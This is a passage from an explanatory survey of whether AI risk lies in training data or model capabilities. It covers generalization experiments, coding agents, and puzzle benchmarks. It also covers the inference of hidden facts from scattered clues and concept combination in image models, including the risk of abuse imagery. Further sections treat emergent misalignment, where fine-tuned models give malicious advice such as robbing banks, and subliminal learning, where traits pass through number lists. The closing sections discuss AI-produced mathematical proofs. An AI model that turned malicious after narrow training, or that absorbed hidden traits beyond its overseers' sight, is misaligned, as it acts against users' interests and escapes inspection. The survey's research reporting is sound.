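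There are four ways to apply two such operations in a row. Models tested on pairs they had seen in training got 100% right. When the researchers trained them on three of the pairs and tested them on the fourth, they got 0.01% right. Their written reasoning was correct, but almost every final answer was wrong. Other models learned the two different operations in one order and were tested on the reverse order. They gave wrong steps but right answers, because the order doesn't change the result. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, sometimes adding or dropping letters to get back to four.

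Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned larger existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They conclude that what looks like reasoning can be a "mirage" produced by patterns from training. The experiments are good evidence that a model can write correct-looking steps without having learned a method that works on new cases. However, the models quickly learned to handle the missing combination when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

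Their theorem is weaker support. It bounds the error on new problems by

error in training + 2B × Δ + a small sampling term,

where B is the largest possible error and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 to 1. If the two have nothing in common, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. So for entirely new problems the theorem is true but sets no limit at all, and it doesn't show that models must fail on them.

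*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) makes the stronger claim that language models can only interpolate. It represents the training examples as points in a mathematical space and draws their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. It argues that a model has no basis for producing anything outside that shape. But the argument assumes that models cannot extrapolate, which is the point in dispute. The convex hull is also a poor boundary for what is new, because in a space with thousands of dimensions even an ordinary new example usually falls outside it.

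### When models can reuse the steps

More recent experiments suggest that a model can handle a new problem if it has learned the steps and can write them down. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. The model trained on chains of three and five operations, then was tested on chains of nine. It got 90.4% right with written steps and 5.7% without them. In other tests, the researchers left one operation out of all the longer training chains and showed it only by itself. The models still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation.

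Liang and colleagues also prove that the error on a whole problem is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its steps, and that the constant doesn't grow with the number of steps. Training therefore has to cover the individual steps but not the complete chain. Errors still add up, so a model that gets each step right 98.9% of the time, with independent errors, completes nine steps correctly about 90% of the time. The model also has to keep track of its progress. When the researchers stopped the models from writing out the current string and the remaining operations at each step, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

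Much smaller models have shown similar results. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), models handled familiar patterns of nested brackets perfectly but failed on new structures, and training on written steps closed much of the gap. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a model practised on problems of at most four steps and then solved every test problem of up to eleven steps.

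One likely reason Zhao's models failed so completely is that they had only four pairs to learn, so it was easy to memorise each pair as a unit. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model starts to combine smaller pieces once this is simpler than memorising every combination, and Liang's training set contained far more combinations than Zhao's.

### The same model with better tools

Unusual programming languages provide a more realistic test. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five leading models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in the common languages Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five obscure languages. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public code projects as these languages. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. Some of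 the difficulty comes from the languages themselves, which their inventors made awkward on purpose. Brainfuck, for instance, has only eight commands, each a single symbol.

Three months later, the same laboratory published *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), in which models could edit files and run programs as often as they liked before submitting an answer. GPT-5.4, which had solved at most 6.2% of the Brainfuck problems in the first study, now solved 98.8%. Across four of the languages it averaged 99.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. The problems were the same, so GPT-5.4 could do more with what it had learned than its low scores in the first study suggested.

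The strongest models often avoided writing the obscure language themselves. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program directly and failed the test. It then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program about 13 times as long, which passed. When the researchers prohibited this method, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Weaker models gained little from more attempts or from written advice describing the method. With a library of working helper code, one of them, Sonnet 4.6, improved from 12 solved problems to 64, but Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7.

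The models solved the problems, even if a sceptic can fairly say that they did so by turning unfamiliar problems into familiar ones. A programmer who did the same would still have solved them, and the language the model worked in matters little for judging danger. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the companies' training data either, so they don't claim that the languages were entirely new to the models.

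### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which players have to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. When it came out in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games without any preparation, while every leading AI model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scoring heavily penalizes extra actions, so a model that takes 100 actions on a level where a good human player takes 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. But the models also struggled with unfamiliar games. Using software that people had built by hand for one known game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

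ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Memory had already made a large difference to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had previously got past the first. So some failures that looked like an inability to handle new problems came from test settings that discarded the model's earlier reasoning.

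The format had been public since March, so practice on similar puzzles may also explain some of the improvement. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on puzzles of the same kind, but his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Outsiders can likewise measure how well Astra plays, but without its training data they can't tell how new the games were to it.

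## Can harm come from training data that looks harmless?

If outsiders could read every item in a model's training data, they could check how new a puzzle was to the model. But the data-based account also requires that they be able to recognise the dangerous items one by one. Inspectors looking for a forbidden recipe will find it if somebody wrote it down. They may miss a danger that lies in what many ordinary items jointly imply, in two concepts that no single item brings together, or in a change of behaviour unrelated to the subject of the items. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, many of them using fine-tuning data, which they can control completely and an inspector could read in full before training.

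### Working out a fact that no document states

To keep a model from learning a fact, a developer can delete every training passage that states it, but other passages may still contain clues. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can recover a fact from such clues. They call this ability out-of-context reasoning because the clues appear only in the training data, not in the prompt (the "context").

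In one experiment, researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on 25,225 short records, each giving the distance or direction between a disguised city and a known one. One record might place City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney, which means it could be anywhere on a large circle around Sydney. A distance from a second known city usually narrows the possibilities to two points, and a third distance determines which is correct. The researchers also added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no single record could identify the city.

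When the researchers asked for the real name of a disguised city, the models gave the right one 56% of the time on average. When they asked which food people commonly eat there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, the models put 57% of the probability on the right answer. The records contained only distances and directions, so the models must have combined the location they had inferred with information from pretraining. They wrote out no reasoning that a person could have monitored. GPT-3.5 failed at the task when given up to 200 of the records in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them, which suggests that the fine-tuned models made the inference during training.

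Another experiment used coins that land heads with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.8. If the two coins are equally likely beforehand, one flip gives only about 0.01 bits of information about which coin it is. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 122 flips to tell the coins apart with 90% confidence. They fine-tuned models on individual flips and then measured the probability each model gave to a bias of 0.8. That probability correctly identified the coin the model had learned from in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. An inspector reading the same data would have seen thousands of records, each showing only heads or tails.

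But the ability was unreliable. After training only on inputs and outputs, models could write correct definitions of simple functions such as x + 14, but they struggled with more complicated ones. They did poorly, though better than chance, at identifying an unnamed mixture of two functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Even so, Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer the hidden fact in cases that matter for safety, where it would be more complex. Their datasets also consisted almost entirely of clues, whereas in pretraining the clues would be scattered among trillions of irrelevant words.

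Later experiments found that models can also infer things about their own behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises two results from 2025. In one, models that had learned to write insecure code could describe their own code as insecure. In the other, a model that had learned the seemingly harmless task of giving 19th-century names for birds began to act in general as if it came from the 19th century.

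### Combining concepts in image models

Image models raise a different problem, because they can combine things they have only seen separately. They are usually diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture that fits a description. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models from scratch on computer-drawn shapes, so they knew which combinations were missing from the data. Four shapes and eight colours make 32 pairings. On the pairings missing from their training data, models that saw only 11 pairings got the shape right about 93% of the time and the colour about 94% of the time. Models that saw three-quarters of the pairings got every missing one right. Adding more pictures of the same pairings didn't help.

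The models failed at other combinations. When they had to draw a given number of a given shape, they got the shape right in only about 10% of the combinations missing from their training data, even after training on three-quarters of all combinations. Still, they were much better at combining familiar things than at producing unfamiliar ones, and they rarely went far beyond the range of their data. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw them up to 24 pixels but failed from 27.

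The most serious practical case is child sexual abuse material. A model could learn what children look like from ordinary photographs and learn about adult sexual content from other pictures, then combine the two without being trained on any abuse images. For this reason, the child-protection organisation Thorn warned in *Safety by Design* (2025) that removing abuse images from training data is not enough. Stability AI, which makes image models itself, acknowledges in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* that some models can combine concepts in this way.

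Past misuse can't show how often image models produce child sexual abuse material solely by combining what they learned from other kinds of images. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image model, was trained on LAION-5B, an enormous collection of captions and links to images. *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI* (Salvaggio, 2024) recounts that David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed that more than 1,000 of the links led to known child sexual abuse material. A case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) adds that the model learned from sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children. Its abusive output could therefore come from training on the abuse material, from combining what it learned from the other two kinds of images, or from both.

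Researchers can't test this directly either, because generating such images on purpose is illegal. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used a harmless substitute, a picture of a child wearing glasses. They removed images of children from two datasets, kept the other images that showed glasses, and trained new models on what remained. They compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding the images of children. The best caught 94%, which would still leave millions of them in a dataset of billions.

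Filtering made the substitute harder to produce, but it could still be produced without much difficulty, though the children in the pictures looked older. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children offers limited protection for models that a company keeps on its own servers. It offers none for open-weight models, because users can train a missing concept back in, even after perfect filtering. As a side effect, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds on one dataset, and on both datasets the women it drew as mothers looked older. They caution that real abuse imagery is more complex than their substitute, so a model's ability to produce the two may differ.

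The view that the dangers come from training data holds up better when a concept is missing from the data altogether. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers removed all people from its training data and then couldn't get it to draw a person. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, found much the same with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They treated 131 classes of dogs and similar animals as permitted and the other 869 classes as forbidden. A model trained only on the permitted classes produced recognisable examples of the forbidden ones 2% of the time, compared with 67% for a model trained on all 1,000 classes.

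The researchers also trained a third model on all the photographs, but designed it to keep what it learned specifically about the forbidden classes in a detachable branch. With that branch detached, the model produced forbidden classes about 0% of the time. It had learned from the same photographs as the model that scored 67%, so someone who inspected only the photographs would have rated the two models equally dangerous. When the researchers used the branch, the model produced forbidden images again, so releasing the whole model would still carry that risk.

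Someone who holds the data-based account can respond by inspecting the whole mixture of images rather than each image alone. Thiel's team recommended against training on images of children at all, particularly in general-purpose models that mix many kinds of images. This policy is sensible for a harm that everyone already knows about. But a photograph of a child in a playground is dangerous only because of what else is in the dataset, and an inspector has to know in advance which combinations to look for. In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues list two related questions as unsolved: how to stop models from combining high-risk concepts, and how much protection an incomplete clean-up gives.

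### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change how a model behaves in areas the training examples don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against people's intentions or interests.

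Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in many other fields. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and for each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 questions that might draw out harmful answers. When they asked a copy trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

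The researchers propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including villains. Fine-tuning on wrong answers then makes the model imitate villains more, because villains are more likely to give wrong answers, and the model picks up their other habits too. To test this, the researchers looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger after the bad fine-tuning. One of them was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. If this explanation is right, the villains come from the pretraining data, but removing them would mean removing a good deal of fiction and history.

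Emergent misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own answers and a grader rewarded the wrong ones. An inspector would have had no set of wrong answers to read before training, but could have found a warning sign in the grader's instructions.

The size of the effect varies widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers mixed ordinary chat data into the harmful examples, and only one of their six models became significantly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but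 uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts its answers afterwards.

The proportion of bad data also matters. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but in the coding data it appeared only once 75% of the code was insecure. Training the model that had learned from insecure code on just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment.

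Most of this data, however, does not look harmless. Insecure code and bad advice are plainly faulty, at least to an expert, and a careful inspector would remove them. But the inspector would probably misjudge the danger, rejecting bad car advice because it could cause breakdowns, not because it could lead to bank robberies. A harder case for the data-based account is a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which few inspectors would consider hazardous. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that this dataset produced emergent misalignment, as did bad medical advice and risky financial advice. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

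### A preference hidden in numbers

Training data looks most harmless in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discarded any reply containing anything other than numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, leaving out the instruction about the animal, and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

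One student model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 10,000 replies from a teacher model that favored wolves. The replies contained only numbers, so reading them would not have revealed the preference, yet the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

The effect was fragile. The 50.4% figure required training and testing to include the same standing instruction, which told the model that it was Qwen. When the researchers removed that instruction for the test, the figure fell to about 13%. The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. It was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the parameters instead. A preference for dolphins never passed to the student, and another model, Llama 3.1, showed no effect at all.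 Nief and colleagues therefore describe subliminal learning as an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

These results show that someone can read the training data and still be completely unable to predict what a model will learn from it. They don't show that a dangerous trait would pass through numbers reliably, since a fondness for wolves is harmless. The theorem about information still holds, because the teacher's preference affected which numbers it wrote, so the numbers carried information about that preference. According to earlier work that Nief and colleagues describe, the effect came from places in the lists where teacher and student would have predicted different digits, and it disappeared when researchers left those places out of the training. An inspector would need both models as well as the numbers to find those places.

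### If the cause is still the data

A defender of the data-based account can reply that the data caused all these results. The researchers produced the behaviour by choosing the examples, and it did not appear when they used correct advice instead of wrong advice. The distance records also contained the clues to Paris. This reply is right about the cause, and it gives developers a good reason to be careful about what they train on.

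In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) traced emergent misalignment to individual training examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence by comparing the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters with the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. They then repeated the training with a fifth of the data removed, trying several ways of choosing which examples to remove.

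| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| chosen at random | about 45% |
| most influential by the estimate | about 40% |
| least influential by the estimate | almost 55% |
| most harmful according to a safety classifier | no significant change |
| least harmful according to the classifier | about 47% |

The classifier, WildGuard, is a program that detects harmful questions and answers. It correctly marked all the bad advice as unsafe, so it would have worked well as a filter for the whole dataset. When the researchers trained a model on an even mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly. But its harmfulness ratings only partly predicted how much misalignment each example caused.

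Nobody could have produced the influence ranking just by reading the data, because the calculation starts from a fine-tuned model's answers to the test questions. Someone must first train the model and find out that it misbehaves. Paulo and colleagues also found that the ranking depends on the model, since the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes. A ranking from one model helped somewhat in filtering another model's data, but it worked best for the model that had produced it.

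According to this reply, the data is still the cause, but inspecting individual items can't be relied on to reveal the danger. The same item can affect one model a lot and another very little, or be harmless until it is combined with something else. To find out what such a dataset will do, a developer has to train a model on it and test the result, as the capability-based account recommends. Inspection still works for dangers that are visible in the items themselves, and removing a whole subject can leave a model ignorant of it, as happened with the missing ImageNet classes.

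It is uncertain how much this matters for real models. The experiments on inference and behaviour used datasets that researchers had built for the purpose, and none showed a model gaining a dangerous skill from a large, filtered pretraining set. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of safeguards for open-weight models, lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from benign data that filters have approved. The review cites out-of-context reasoning as one reason to ask, and notes that no theory can yet predict which capabilities a given body of training data will produce.

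## Can models produce things that were in nobody's data?

Most of the experiments described so far used small models or artificial tasks, so a sceptic could accept the results and still doubt that real systems produce anything new. A fairer test of the content claim is whether a model can produce something new that also works, such as a winning strategy or a valid proof. Newness alone is too easy a test, since even a string of random digits can be new.

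### A program with no human games

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without any human examples. It knew only the rules and started by playing at random. Within 24 hours, it reached a superhuman level in all three games and convincingly beat a world-champion program in each, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

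AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these numbers to explore promising continuations, and the move it selects is usually better than the move the network rated highest. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself this way, and training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. The improved network guides the search better, so the next games provide better moves to learn from.

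Someone inspecting AlphaZero's data before training would have found nothing but the rules, because AlphaZero itself produced the games it learned from.

Board games are an unusually favourable setting, though. The rules determine exactly what each move leads to, so a program can play millions of games without trying anything in the real world. Each game has a clear result, and in self-play the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. By contrast, a chemist who wants to know what a new compound does usually has to make and test it.

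AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that the same design learned chess, shogi and Go, but that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

### Practising against a checker

Language models can practise in a similar way when a computer can check their answers. The problem might be a mathematics question with a known answer or a programming task with a set of tests. A common version of the method works like this:

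1. The training software gives the model a problem, and the model writes several attempts, say eight, including its reasoning.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software compares each reward with the average. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the right attempts become a little more likely and those in the wrong attempts a little less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment so that one lucky batch can't distort the model.
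5. The software repeats this with other problems, using the adjusted model.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works best on problems the model already solves occasionally. AlphaZero was less affected, because even a game between two weak players can have a winner.

### New ability or better reliability?

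Researchers disagree about whether this practice gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. To find out, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They call the earlier version the base model. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

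1 − (1 − p)^k.

The number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model can solve 90% of the problems in a test, but succeeds in only 2% of its attempts at each one. After reinforcement learning, it succeeds in 60% of its attempts on 70% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 42% |
| 16 | 25% | 70% |
| 128 | 83% | 70% |

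With a single attempt the trained model looks far more capable, but with 128 attempts the base model solves more problems.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts at each problem. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

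A model that guesses often enough will sometimes be right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, helped models find good solutions sooner but didn't teach them new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

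These findings support the content claim less than they might seem to. Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models, not with the base models' training data, and a base model's correct solution may itself be new. Whether a solution is "already in" a base model is also a matter of degree. They acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Their result is meaningful because the base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts.

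Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found in *ProRL* that longer training can add abilities. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Afterwards it solved some kinds of problem that the base model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the base model was already strong, the range of solvable problems stayed the same or shrank, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

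A model can go beyond its training data by combining skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model a set of simple operations on strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two operations, and it learned to solve problems that combined more than two. Ordinary next-token training on the same kind of problem did not have this effect. The ability to combine operations also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic steps.

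*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues against Yue and colleagues. A curriculum is a planned sequence of tasks, usually from easier to harder, that can keep a model succeeding often enough to learn.

The two sets of results are compatible. Short training on a fixed set of problems seems mostly to make a model more reliable, while longer training on varied or combined tasks can extend what it is able to do. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually beat the base model, and suggested that practice over many steps in an interactive environment might help. Nobody outside the leading companies can settle the question for the largest models, because doing so requires running their base models hundreds of times on the same problems.

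The dispute also matters less for danger than for the theory of learning. If a user can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, raising the success rate from 2% to 60% makes a nearly useless model helpful, whether or not its abilities are new. A user with an automatic checker, which people looking for software flaws often have, may need only the base model, because the checker can pick out the one good attempt in a hundred.

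### Proofs that nobody had written

The clearest counterexamples to the content claim come from mathematics. OpenAI's mistake over the Erdős problems in 2025 showed that when a model appears to solve a little-known problem, it may only have retrieved an existing solution. This is much less likely with famous problems, because specialists have spent decades looking for solutions and would have recognised one.

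Many of the new proofs, like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, are also written in Lean, where a small program called a kernel checks each step against basic logical axioms. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later that day, as Aaronson recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result, known as VP ≠ VNP, is about two quantities that anyone can calculate from a square table of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, then

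determinant = ad − bc
permanent = ad + bc.

For larger tables, one picks a number from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiplies them. Each possible way of picking gives one product. The permanent adds up all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. A table with 13 rows has more than six billion products, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out.

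The determinant has a shortcut. Subtracting the top row from the bottom row changes the bottom row to c − a, d − b, so the determinant becomes a(d − b) − b(c − a). This still equals ad − bc because the two extra terms cancel. Repeating such subtractions can fill half the table with zeros, leaving only a single product. For 13 rows, this takes fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions.

In the permanent, the extra terms add up instead of cancelling. The same subtraction changes ad + bc into ad + bc − 2ab, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Valiant conjectured that no other efficient shortcut exists either. Claude proved that for a table with n rows, any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least

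2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

steps once n is large enough, where c is some positive constant. For comparison, n⁵ equals 2^(5 × log n) if the logarithm is in base 2. Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI's proof gives a somewhat weaker bound, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3.

Nine days later, Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep the points of some smaller part of the space within that part, and Claude built one that doesn't.

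Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that Claude's proof passed three independent checkers. Two mathematicians had announced the opposite answer in 2013, then withdrew their proof when a gap came to light, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). Two more papers defended that answer in 2023, according to the GCY audit. A model that only repeated the literature might well have given the wrong answer.

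OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven. But those successes included the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists about a dozen results that could each have been the result of the year in some field.

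Unreleased models produced these results, but a public model has made discoveries too. In November, three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

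### Are the proofs only recombinations?

One reply is that these proofs only combine methods mathematicians already knew, and there is good evidence for this. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. In El Mostrador's *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Antieau points out that the model followed an approach others had been developing for years. In the same article, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford says that AI widens the range of what people can prove, but not the range of ideas they can explore.

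In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow similarly traces the proof of Valiant's conjecture to known tools, including diagonalization, which he had surveyed in 2000. Diagonalization shows that an object is missing from a list by making it differ from every item on the list in at least one place. Claude's work on invariant subspaces also drew on a construction from an OpenAI result on a related, easier problem. OpenAI had published that result only in October, and Claude read it while working on the proof, so at least one ingredient came from that reading.

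Anthropic describes an even clearer case of recombination, from August 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that certain solutions of an equation all lie on a single line, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Claude raised this proven minimum to 67.2% by combining several published results. Anthropic credits Claude with one important step, treating two kinds of solution together. The rest came from earlier papers, but none of them contained the new figure or a proof of it.

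Some discoveries may owe more to search than to insight. In July 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions that move points around according to polynomial formulas. For example, one such function moves the point (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another polynomial formula undoes it by subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first. The conjecture was that a polynomial formula can undo any such function that never flattens or folds the space around any point, in a precise sense. Claude's formula meets that condition but sends different points to the same place, so no function can undo it. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that the formula fits in a social media post and leaves the two-dimensional case open.

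The formula was new, and it settled a question mathematicians had been unable to answer since 1939, even if the search for it needed no deep idea. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed by the result. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, he says it is the kind of thing he would expect AI to be able to do, since machines can check many polynomials that people can't.

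The recombination reply fits some of the October results less well. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture. After a first look at OpenAI's proof, she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Aaronson also says that a faster method for multiplying large tables of numbers takes a completely different approach from earlier methods. When they wrote, people had barely begun to understand these proofs, so it is too early to tell how much in them is new.

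Even if every proof turns out to be a recombination, that supports only a weaker version of the content claim, in which a model builds its products out of pieces from its data. The same is true of most work by human mathematicians, and it doesn't imply that an inspector could find the product by searching the data. Specialists had read the papers behind the proof of Valiant's conjecture for decades without seeing how to put them together.

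A narrower claim, that models don't supply new concepts, may still be correct. But it offers little reassurance, because a harmful product rarely needs a new concept. A new poison, for example, is only a new arrangement of familiar atoms.

### Designing molecules, proteins and genomes

New designs are easy to produce in biology and chemistry. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and living things mostly use 20 kinds. A chain of 100 amino acids therefore has 20¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10¹³⁰, so almost any design picked at random will be new. Finding a useful one is hard, and usually only a laboratory test can show whether a design is useful.

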